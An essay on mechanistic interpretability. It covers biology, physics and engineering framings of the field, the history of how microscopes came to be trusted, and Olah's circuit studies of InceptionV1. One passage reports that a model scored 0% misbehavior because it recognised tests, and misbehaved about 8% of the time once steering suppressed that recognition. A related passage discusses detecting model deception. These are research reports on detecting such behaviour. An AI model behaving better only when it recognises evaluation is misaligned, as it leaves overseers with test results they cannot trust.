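# Interpretability as biology, physics or engineering

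## What interpretability studies, and three ideas of what kind of work it is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out how trained neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, work inside. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the rules by which the trained network turns a question into an answer. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules from the network itself. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes both scientific and engineering goals for it. Researchers disagree about which established science, if any, it should resemble. Some treat it as a biology of individual networks, some want a physics with general laws, and some see it as a branch of engineering that produces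 tools.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. It starts from numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and ends in numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Units called neurons do the calculating, layer by layer. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another) and adds up the results. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero:

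output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A positive weight excites the neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. For example, a neuron with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0 outputs 6 − 4 = 2 when the inputs are 3 and 4. If the second input rises to 7, the total is −1, so the output is zero.

After training, a network's weights stay fixed, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, differ from one input to the next.

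Training sets the weights. They begin as random numbers, and the developers choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, then repeats one small step a great many times:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

θ stands for all the weights together and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and η sets the size of the step. Each step therefore nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count four components in any such system: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule.

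None of the four needs to contain a rule for recognising a dog or completing a sentence. Any ability the network has to do these things ends up in the weights as a by-product of lowering the loss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks are grown, not built, a phrase common in the field.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs one more token. It produces whole paragraphs by running repeatedly, with each new token added to the text. Most current models are transformers, which combine two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025)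 studies one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku from the AI company Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin".

### Features, circuits and ways of testing them

A complete list of the model's activations would not explain how it gets to Austin, so researchers look for patterns in the list, called features, that represent something. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a function that gives one number for each input, and identifies it with a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, certain features become active when the text is about Texas.

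Sometimes a single neuron corresponds to a single feature. InceptionV1, an image network that Olah and colleagues studied, has families of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. But it also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Researchers try to separate the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent activations using a few features from a very large dictionary.

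Researchers still disagree about how necessary that separation is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders did. The field also has no agreed formal definition of a feature. Lindsey and colleagues call their notion of a feature fuzzy, and Simon and colleagues list a precise definition as an open problem.

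A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. InceptionV1 detects cars with a neuron whose incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin".

A diagram of that kind is a guess until somebody tests it, and the standard test is an intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation or a weight to see what else changes. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, it named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for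 saying a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. Suppressing the features for one step left the unrelated step mostly intact, as the diagram predicted. They also found signs of a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. For example, they could record the activations on a thousand sentences, half French and half English, and train a probe to tell the languages apart. Success would show that the activations contain information about the language, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

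Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to change its behavior. Anthropic's researchers used it in 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misbehavior in their existing tests. The score was misleading because the model had become good at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, which they had obtained from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misbehavior was roughly 8%. The case appears in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025.

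### The strange science

Interpretability researchers work under conditions most scientists would envy. Chris Olah, who led the work on InceptionV1, compared them with the conditions in neuroscience in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist records from a limited number of cells, through noise, in an animal that will die. Even a full wiring diagram of the animal's brain would not show how strong the connections are. With an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of images, get exactly the same numbers on a second run, switch off any neuron and edit any weight.

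A neural network can also have fewer distinct neurons to study than a brain. Image networks like InceptionV1 reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so InceptionV1's early vision has about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. Researchers can also all study the same neurons, and Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector.

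Complete access to a model's weights has not been enough for researchers to understand it. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Nobody would have expected this from ordinary reliability testing. Anyone with the model could already read all its weights, but the mistake made sense only when researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

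In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, the machine instructions left when the readable source code is gone. An engineer can inspect each instruction and still not know what the program is for. A network is harder to understand in one respect, because it never had source code.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "The Strange Science" because it studies a mathematical object with the methods of natural science. A neural network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs, and the sciences that study such objects, such as algebra, normally proceed by proof from axioms. Interpretability researchers mostly aren't trying to prove theorems. They want to know why a particular network handles new cases the way it does, and they investigate as naturalists would, by observing, guessing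 and trying to refute the guess. This reverses the usual order of natural science. Physicists start from observations and work towards a formalism that describes them, whereas interpretability researchers have the whole formalism from the start and use observation to make sense of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask the reader to imagine a physicist who knew all the fundamental particles and forces and could move each atom at will, but still did not understand the system the atoms made up.

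The reversal is perhaps less unusual than it sounds. Meteorologists have long had the equations for moving air, and they too run simulations and search the output for patterns. But they can't measure every parcel of air exactly or replay yesterday's storm with one gust removed, whereas interpretability researchers can do the equivalent with a network. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of describing a network to the number of interacting parts and the lack of simple structure in its training data, since nothing about the network is hidden.

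### Three framings

If complexity is the obstacle, people can reasonably differ about what would count as overcoming it.

The biological framing likens a trained network to an organism, to be understood through dissection, description and case studies. Training corresponds to evolution, a simple process with intricate results. Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers do better to study them like living things than merely as technical artefacts. In practice, this means splitting an ability into sub-functions, locating each one in some part of the system and manipulating those parts.

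In the physics framing, understanding means having quantitative laws that hold across many networks. Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the equations of training, makes numerical predictions and has explicitly stated limits. They expect it to mainly describe aggregate behavior, such as how a model's error falls as the model grows, much as Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

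In the engineering view, researchers show understanding by building tools that do a job better than the alternatives. Google DeepMind asks its researchers to choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test directly yet. It asks them to try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or training a probe, and to develop more elaborate ones only if those fail.

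| Framing | What a network is compared to | What counts as progress | What counts as rigor | What a satisfying result looks like | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | An organism shaped by training as evolution shapes species | New features and circuits described; better instruments for seeing them | Falsifiable claims about a particular network, which interventions then test | An account of how one network does one thing, step by step | Hand-picked cases that say little about the rest of the network |
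| Physical | A physical system with very many interacting parts | A law or solvable model that covers more networks than the last one | Quantitative predictions, checked by measurement, with stated limits | A short equation that predicts a measurable quantity in networks not yet trained | Laws that hold only in simplified settings, or that leave out what the network's computations mean |
| Engineering | A machine that somebody has to test, repair and control | Better results on a proxy task | Comparison with simple baselines on a task with a checkable outcome | A tool that does a needed job better than the alternatives, even if nobody fully knows why | Overfitting the proxy, so that the score rises and the real goal gets no closer |

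People who work within each framing acknowledge its kind of failure. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. Simon and colleagues concede that a quantitative theory of training will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on its benchmark and still miss any deception that mattered.

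The finding about the apple with the paper label can look finished or barely started, depending on the frame. A researcher in the biological frame would treat the neurons that respond to both picture and word as the discovery, and would next trace their inputs and outputs. A researcher in the physical frame would ask whether every model trained on captioned pictures develops such neurons, and how their number depends on the amount of data. An engineer would ask whether knowing about the neurons helps stop the label from fooling the model, and whether simply training on more photographs of labelled objects would have done the same.

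Philosophers of science have encountered this variation in standards in other fields. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) observes that one prominent account of what makes a science intelligible was developed around physics, where theory comes first. Neuroscience has little unifying theory and many models, often adapted from theorems that mathematicians developed for other purposes. The paper concludes that the account should be broadened to include neuroscience.

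Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation, and their positions do not correspond neatly to the rows of the table. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism, the search for the one true algorithm inside a network, and contrasts it with approaches that value an explanation for its usefulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist side. They define an explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations, so matching outputs are not enough. For example, two programs may sort every list correctly by different methods. An explanation of one would then be false of the other, though the difference may not matter to someone who only needs sorted lists.

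A researcher can hold several of these views at once, and many seem to. Eric Michaud co-wrote both the proposal by Simon and colleagues for a physics of learning and the survey by Sharkey and colleagues. Jack Lindsey was the lead author of the study that compares a language model to an organism, and his team also did the steering work on Sonnet 4.5 that Google DeepMind presents as a model of practical research. Simon and colleagues describe physics, biology and even psychology as levels for studying the same network, and expect to need all of them. The Google DeepMind team allows research that starts from curiosity alone, but only for about two weeks before the researcher has to look for a task to test the insight on.

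## 1665 to 1981: how microscopes came to be trusted

Interpretability researchers often compare their tools to the microscope, as Chris Olah and his collaborators did in *Zoom In*. The precedent is partly encouraging, because microscopes revealed cells and bacteria. But for about two centuries after the first discoveries, capable observers disagreed about whether what they saw was in the specimen or came from the lens. Biologists had a similar dispute over the electron microscope as late as the 1970s.

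### Cells in cork, animals in pepper water

Robert Hooke, who performed experiments for the Royal Society in London, published *Micrographia* in 1665. In a thin slice of cork he saw small empty boxes, which he called cells because they reminded him of the rooms in a monastery. The book also contained the first published picture of a microorganism, a mould, as Gest (2004) notes in *The discovery of microorganisms by Robert Hooke and Antoni Van Leeuwenhoek*. Many of Hooke's drawings showed the fine structure of things his readers could hold in their hands, such as a fly or a piece of cork.

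Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, used microscopes with a single small lens mounted between two metal plates. In September 1674 he wrote to the Royal Society about creatures in lake water that he judged to be over a thousand times smaller than a cheese mite. Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, had published almost all of his earlier letters. According to Lane (2015), *The unseen world*, only three of the next twelve were published, and none of the three mentioned the little animals. The astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who had tried and failed to see some of what Leeuwenhoek saw, suspected "illusions of his sight".

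Leeuwenhoek defended himself in October 1676 with a long letter written as a diary. Much of it describes his precautions. He caught rain in a new porcelain dish and found nothing alive in it. He replaced evaporated water with melted snow, the purest water he could get, and checked his samples daily, often seeing nothing for a week before animals appeared in large numbers. In pepper water he found some so small that 100 of them, end to end, would not span a grain of sand. He counted 80 grains of sand to the inch, so each animal was less than about 3 thousandths of a millimetre long, the size of bacteria.

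He also sent statements from eight respectable witnesses, but he refused to explain how he used his microscopes, so the Society had to work out a method. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried and failed. Hooke took over in the autumn of 1677, and *Hooke's Three Tries*, on the website Lens on Leeuwenhoek, follows his attempts through the Society's minutes. On 1 November he examined ordinary pump water and saw nothing. A week later he used a better microscope and rainwater in which peppercorns had steeped for two or three days, but failed again. At the third attempt the animals appeared. Christopher Wren and Grew were among those who saw them, and according to the minutes there was "no longer any doubt".

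Confirmation had taken three years from the first report, but people later came to doubt it. Hooke found that single lenses gave a clearer image than compound microscopes, which have two or more, but were hard on the eyes. Later microscopists mostly chose compound microscopes despite the blurrier image. Some of them reported tiny human figures crouching in semen, which hurt the instrument's reputation. By the nineteenth century few people believed that Leeuwenhoek could have seen bacteria. In 1981 Brian Ford found some of Leeuwenhoek's original specimens in the Royal Society's library and photographed them through one of Leeuwenhoek's surviving microscopes, which resolved details smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Robertson (2023), in *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023*, has since published photographs of bacteria taken through a modern copy.

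### Globules and cells

Leeuwenhoek's critics had doubted something real, but in the 1820s flawed lenses led some observers to believe in things that weren't there. A simple lens focuses blue and red light at different distances, which puts coloured fringes around every detail. It also focuses rays passing near its edge at a different distance from those passing through its middle, which blurs each point. Xavier Bichat, the French anatomist who founded histology, the study of tissues, would not have a microscope in his laboratory in 1800. In *Microscopes* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes his reason, which was that people who observe in obscure conditions each see in their own way.

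Henri Milne-Edwards, a French zoologist, had more confidence in the instrument. In 1823 he reported that all the tissues he examined, whatever their origin, consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, traces the globules to the lenses. Makers reduced the smearing by putting a small aperture behind the lens, which cut off the rays near the edge. But light spreads out when it passes through a narrow opening, an effect called diffraction, and this limits the detail a lens can separate. Ernst Abbe worked out the theory in 1873, and its usual modern form is:

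d = λ / (2 × NA)

Here d is the smallest distance between two lines that the lens can show as separate, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a narrow cone, d is large, and finer structure blurs into patches of light whose shape depends more on the lens than on the specimen. Milne-Edwards found the same globules everywhere, which must have looked like a law of living matter, but a defect in the instrument would also be expected to produce them everywhere, since he used the same kind of lens for every specimen.

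Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant, improved microscopes in his spare time. Opticians already made lenses from two kinds of glass whose colour errors cancelled. Lister discovered that such a lens also produces very little blur when the object is at one of two positions. A second lens can magnify the first lens's image without adding much blur if that image falls at one of the second lens's own two positions. In 1827 he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin published descriptions of blood and other tissues that no longer included the globules. They saw fibres in muscle and no nucleus in human red blood cells.

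Bracegirdle tested a microscope that Lister had designed in 1826 and took clear photographs of the stripes in muscle through it. Its numerical aperture is 0.16, so in green light it can resolve details about 1.7 thousandths of a millimetre apart, roughly half the width of one of the globules. X-rays showed that the surviving lens isn't built on Lister's two-part plan, and Bracegirdle supposes that a stronger one has been lost. Even a modest lens, properly corrected, was apparently enough to show that the globules weren't real.

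The correction came within four years, and Milne-Edwards soon modified his conclusions. But Hacking finds serious debate as late as the 1860s about whether globules were artifacts, meaning products of the instrument or the preparation. Some recent writers are also wary of the standard story. Wilk's *Reconstructing the History of the Globule Hypothesis* attributes it to "some historians of science" and revisits the evidence. Foland's *The Body through the Lens* (2014) re-examines the related claim that microscopy stagnated before the new lenses.

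The cell theory followed almost at once. Matthias Schleiden argued in 1838 that plants consist of cells, and Theodor Schwann extended the claim to animals in 1839. Like the globule theory, it proposed one small unit found in all living things. But cells differed in size and shape from one tissue to another, and they had parts, notably a nucleus, by which Schwann recognised them. By 1840 a range of good microscopes was on sale, so other people could look for themselves. Schleiden and Schwann wrongly thought that new cells condensed out of a formless substance, and not until the 1850s did Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow establish that cells come from the division of other cells. Better lenses were only part of the reason for progress. Living matter is mostly transparent, and Hacking gives much of the credit for the discoveries after 1860 to the new aniline dyes, which made its parts visible.

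### The mesosome

Dyes and other treatments can create structures as well as reveal them. The electron microscope, which forms an image with a beam of electrons, needs a vacuum and extremely thin specimens. Biologists therefore treated bacteria with a fixative, usually osmium tetroxide, to hold their structure in place, then set them in resin and sliced them. From the 1950s the slices showed a folded bag of membrane inside certain bacteria, which was named the mesosome in 1960. Researchers soon proposed that it was the bacterial equivalent of the mitochondrion, which supplies energy in larger cells, or that it held the bacterium's DNA and pulled the two copies apart when the cell divided.

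Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls how he came to doubt the mesosome. Around 1967 he began to freeze bacteria, break them open and make metal replicas of the broken surfaces, a method that needs no fixative. He found no mesosomes unless he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them. When he presented the results at conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes "outspoken hostility", and he ended his 1971 paper with a mild request for care. Other experiments showed that the fixatives damaged membranes directly. Microbiologists gave up the mesosome in the first half of the 1980s, more than 20 years after it was named and over a decade after Nanninga's first paper on the problem.

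The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* describes the mesosome data as perfectly replicable, so carelessness doesn't explain the delay. But nobody managed to isolate a mesosome from broken cells, as biologists routinely do with mitochondria. Mesosomes may still be a sign of an injured membrane. In the experiments described in *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, similar membranes appeared in bacteria that an antibacterial compound had damaged, and were not conspicuous in untreated ones.

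### Hacking's argument

In 1981, a few years before biologists stopped believing in the mesosome, Hacking published "Do We See Through a Microscope?", which he later reworked as the chapter *Microscopes*. He was arguing against the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that accepting a scientific theory means believing only its claims about observable things. Van Fraassen counted seeing Jupiter's moons through a telescope as observation, because we could in principle travel there and look. We can't shrink to the size of a microbe to look at one, so by his standard seeing it through a microscope isn't observation.

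Hacking replies with a laboratory example. Electron micrographs of blood platelets show small dots, called dense bodies, which his teacher Richard Skaer expected to prove were artifacts. Skaer fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them in the electron microscope. He then prepared the same slices for a fluorescence microscope, which picks up light that the specimen itself gives off. In each square the dots had the same arrangement in both pictures, and within five minutes of examining the results Skaer knew he had been wrong. The two instruments rely on almost entirely unrelated physics, and Hacking says it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern again and again. The argument doesn't depend on knowing what dense bodies are.

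People also need little theory of how a microscope works to trust it. Before Abbe, they had the wrong explanation of the ordinary microscope, yet much of what they believed from looking through it was true. Physicists once took the images from the field emission microscope to be shadows of molecules. They later decided that the images came from diffraction, but kept trusting them.

Being able to manipulate a specimen is another reason to trust the microscope. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into a chosen part of a cell, press a plunger and watch the fluid come out where the needle is. Hacking thinks that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things like this, as divers learn to see underwater by swimming around.

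The grid is Hacking's answer to van Fraassen. Its makers draw it large, with pen and ink, reduce it photographically and deposit metal on the result. The letters they drew are visible on the reduced grid through almost any kind of microscope. To doubt the image, someone would have to suppose that a reliable manufacturing process had failed and that a dozen unrelated instruments had all produced the same false image.

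Hacking calls agreement between instruments an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief, and the mesosome became the test case. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that agreement had misled microscopists, who for 15 years interpreted specimens prepared by a variety of techniques as evidence for mesosomes. Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that the more varied body of evidence eventually went against mesosomes. Robert Hudson thought microscopists had instead asked whether their preparation was reliable and found that it damaged membranes. Marcel Weber saw the case as an ordinary causal experiment that linked the fixative to the mesosome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Culp's position has a gap because nobody has a measure of which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more varied.

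Weber's reading best fits Nanninga's work, because the decisive step was to leave out one chemical and then put it back. That doesn't refute Hacking, who asked for instruments with different physical principles. Preparations that begin with the same fixative are not independent checks on that fixative's effects, however many there are.

### Checks for a new instrument

Together, these cases suggest four checks, and each has a rough counterpart for neural networks.

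| Check | What the researcher does | Example from microscopy | Possible counterpart for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sample | Examines something whose structure is already known | The lettered grid | A small network whose rules the researcher wrote by hand |
| Blank sample | Runs the whole procedure where the structure should be absent | Leeuwenhoek's rainwater from a new dish | A network with random weights, before any training |
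| Independent instrument | Examines the same spot by a method that shares no doubtful step | Dense bodies seen with electrons and with fluorescence | A second method with different assumptions about what a feature is |
| Manipulation | Changes the structure and watches for the expected effect | Fluid injected into a chosen part of a cell | An intervention on the feature |

The checks depend on one another. When Hooke found nothing in pump water, he could not tell whether the water was empty or his microscope was too weak, and his failure with pepper water a week later did not settle the question. A blank result is informative only if the instrument can find the structure when it is present. Testing the instrument on a known sample, however, does not show whether it will fail on objects that differ from that sample in some important way.

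Researchers have since put sparse autoencoders through versions of several of these checks, but the comparison with microscopes is weakest for tests on a known sample. A microscopist can start with a fruit fly, which is visible to the naked eye, and increase the magnification gradually, checking each view against the last. The grid was also large enough to read before it was shrunk. A network's features are not visible at any size. Researchers know of a feature for Texas only through tools of the kind whose reliability is in question, so van Fraassen's objection has more force here than it had against microscopes. Testing on a hand-built network helps, but its designer chose its features, and a trained network may not store information in the same way.

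Independent methods are also harder to find in interpretability. Electron and fluorescence microscopes rely on different physical processes, whereas most interpretability methods start from the same activations. Many also assume that features are directions, so their results could agree because of what the methods share, just as micrographs could agree because the cells were all treated with the same fixative.

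Neural networks are easier to manipulate than cells. Hacking describes bursting a cell wall with the needle and having to start again on another specimen, whereas an interpretability researcher can always go back to the intact network.

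## 2015 to 2021: neural networks as objects of natural science

Olah and a small group of collaborators spent several years building a tool that made pictures of what single neurons respond to. By 2020, when they were at OpenAI, they had seen enough of these pictures to propose studying a network as naturalists study an organism. They compared interpretability to early microscopy.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

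In 2015 Alex Mordvintsev, Olah and a colleague at Google released DeepDream, a program that changed a photograph step by step to strengthen whatever patterns a network detected in it. Eyes and dogs' faces appeared in clouds. Olah recalled in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that several neuroscientists wrote to ask whether DeepDream could explain what people see on drugs.

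Feature visualization applies the same idea to one neuron at a time. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes its pixels so that the neuron fires more strongly:

x(t+1) = x(t) + η∇a(x(t))

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation and η is the step size. The procedure resembles training, except that it changes the image instead of the weights. After many steps, the noise has turned into a curve, a patch of fur or the front of a car.

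Photographs that excite a neuron can mislead, because a neuron that fires for clocks might be responding to the round rim. Everything in an optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so Olah treats the image as evidence of what causes the neuron to fire, not only of what correlates with its firing. The colours are often garish, mainly, he thinks, because the procedure looks for the strongest possible stimulus, which tends to be extreme. A curve detector also fires more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, whatever the colours are, so the procedure can produce any strong contrast.

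Olah's group also used the pictures to label neurons. Researchers often inspected the weights in a network's first layer, where the inputs are red, green and blue, but hardly ever those in later layers, because a weight between two neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons do. Having a picture of each neuron makes the weight interpretable. Olah had earlier tried to understand networks through topology and through simplified maps of their activations, but neither had worked well for him. He told 80,000 Hours that he ended up with an "almost stupidly simple approach" of finding out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect.

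### Three claims, one of them probably wrong

Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* in March 2020 as the first of a series of short articles on circuits in the online journal Distill. They argued that a new science sometimes begins when an instrument shows a finer level of detail, as cell biology began with the microscope. They made three claims about neural networks, modelled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's claim about how cells form was badly wrong. They chose him partly for that reason, because they thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might prove false.

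"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form in models trained for different tasks, which it called universality. It also offered these claims as advice about how to study a network.

The claim about features was controversial. Many researchers suspected that neurons which seemed to detect ears or cars were responding to textures that often accompany them. Olah and colleagues replied that after thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, they found most of them understandable. Some neurons in early layers, which *Zoom In* calls high-low frequency detectors, fire when one side of their view has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Curve detectors were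 already known from the visual cortex of animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes, but Olah had never heard anyone predict high-low frequency detectors. This is some evidence that the researchers weren't only finding what they were looking for.

But some neurons were hard to interpret because they had no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Such neurons also make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each.

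The most striking circuit in "Zoom In" detects dog heads. InceptionV1 has one chain of neurons for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two chains inhibit each other at each step, and a neuron at the end combines them and fires for a head facing either way. The network could instead have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. "Zoom In" also describes a neuron that detects cars cleanly, but the next layer spreads the car signal across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs rarely appear together, the network can use the same neurons for both and still tell them apart. The paper introduced the term superposition to describe this.

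They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several image networks, including some trained on pictures of places instead of the usual ImageNet photographs of objects and animals. Whether universality held would determine what kind of science was possible. If it held strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it failed, they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

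### What should count as evidence

*Zoom In* also proposed a way to judge such work. The historian Thomas Kuhn distinguished periods when a scientific community shares a paradigm, an accepted way of posing and settling questions, from periods when it has none and struggles to make progress. Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability still lacked a paradigm, because its researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to evaluate results.

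Other researchers wanted to borrow a standard from a neighbouring field. Those from machine learning tended to want benchmarks, which score each interpretability method on a fixed test. Those who studied how people use computers preferred user studies, which test whether an explanation helps somebody. Olah and colleagues proposed to treat the network as natural scientists treat an organism, by making empirical claims about it that an experiment could refute. They did not make benchmarks or user studies their main standard because both measure whether a method is useful, not whether its findings are true.

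Claims about a whole network are rarely precise enough to test, so Olah and colleagues made claims about small circuits. A circuit of a dozen features has few enough weights for a person to examine them all. A researcher who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when someone edits one of its weights, and a wrong prediction counts against the explanation. For very small circuits, checking the explanation becomes a mathematical problem. However, understanding a dozen features reveals little about what the whole network will do. Olah and colleagues hoped that statements about behavior could eventually be broken down into statements about circuits, which would then serve as a foundation for the field.

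In "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah and his coauthors took the view that research could be rigorous without numbers. They suspected that some of their colleagues worried interpretability was too qualitative to be scientific, and replied that the discovery of cells had been a qualitative result too. Researchers who study language models have since made the same argument.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

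The group chose curve detectors as its test case. Almost everyone agreed that networks contain edge detectors, many doubted that they contain ear detectors, and curves lie in between. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the input, so a researcher can follow every connection back to the pixels. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1, each of which fires for a curve at a particular angle.

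The researchers wanted to show that curves themselves make the neurons fire, that the neurons respond to many sorts of curve and have no important second function, and that together they cover every angle. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. When they rotated photographs that excited one neuron, its response faded as its neighbour's rose. The ten neurons left some gaps in the full circle, and other neurons that respond to two angles at once helped to fill them.

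The claim that the neurons had no second function was the hardest to establish, and it required manual work. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images for one neuron, 3b:379, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had made the neuron fire. The images that excited the neuron most were reliably curves. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images he had labelled as curves had produced a weak response or none.

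The researchers argued that counting images was the wrong measure, because a strong response affects the rest of the network more than a weak one. They weighted each level of activation by its size:

contribution of activation a = a × p(a)

where p(a) is how often the neuron reaches that level. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 on a hundred images and 100 on a single image gets half of its total output from that one image. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the output of 3b:379.

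They attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and misfires. When they visualised which earlier neurons had made 3b:379 fire, many of the images labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. Cammarata had found these hard to judge, because staring at hundreds of curves left him with afterimages. The explanation is plausible, but it uses the network's own earlier detectors to correct the human labels, so it is weaker evidence than the blind sorting.

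Artificial drawings gave the researchers more control. Simple curves at the right angle raised the neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness hardly mattered. Corners excited the neuron when one of their sides lined up with part of its preferred curve, and rounding the corner off strengthened the response. But changes in angle or curvature that were barely visible to a person could move the activation by several standard deviations.

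They had expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They thought later studies need not take as long, because the basics of a neuron family were usually clear at a glance. However, a glance would not have uncovered the fragility or the troublesome 45%.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

The weights provided another kind of evidence. Layer 3b gets much of its information about curves from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects an early detector to a later one. When both prefer the same angle, the positive weights form the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve that line up along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights at the same positions. The whole pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred angle.

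In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this understanding to write a replacement for the learned neurons, a small network whose weights they set by hand. On synthetic curves with a range of angles and radii, the hand-written neurons approximated the learned ones. In a review for the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah reported that the network had about 50,000 parameters and that its author had set them without looking at the originals. He added that, unlike the learned neurons, the hand-written ones did not cope well with changes of colour and texture.

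In Shah's summary of the algorithm, edge filters combine into crude lines, crude lines into better lines and early curves, and these into full curves. At each step the positive weights follow the shape that the next neuron detects, and each shape comes in many rotated copies. This repetition is called equivariance, and it means that a reader who understands one copy understands the rest. Shah estimated that this reduces the work of understanding the network about fiftyfold.

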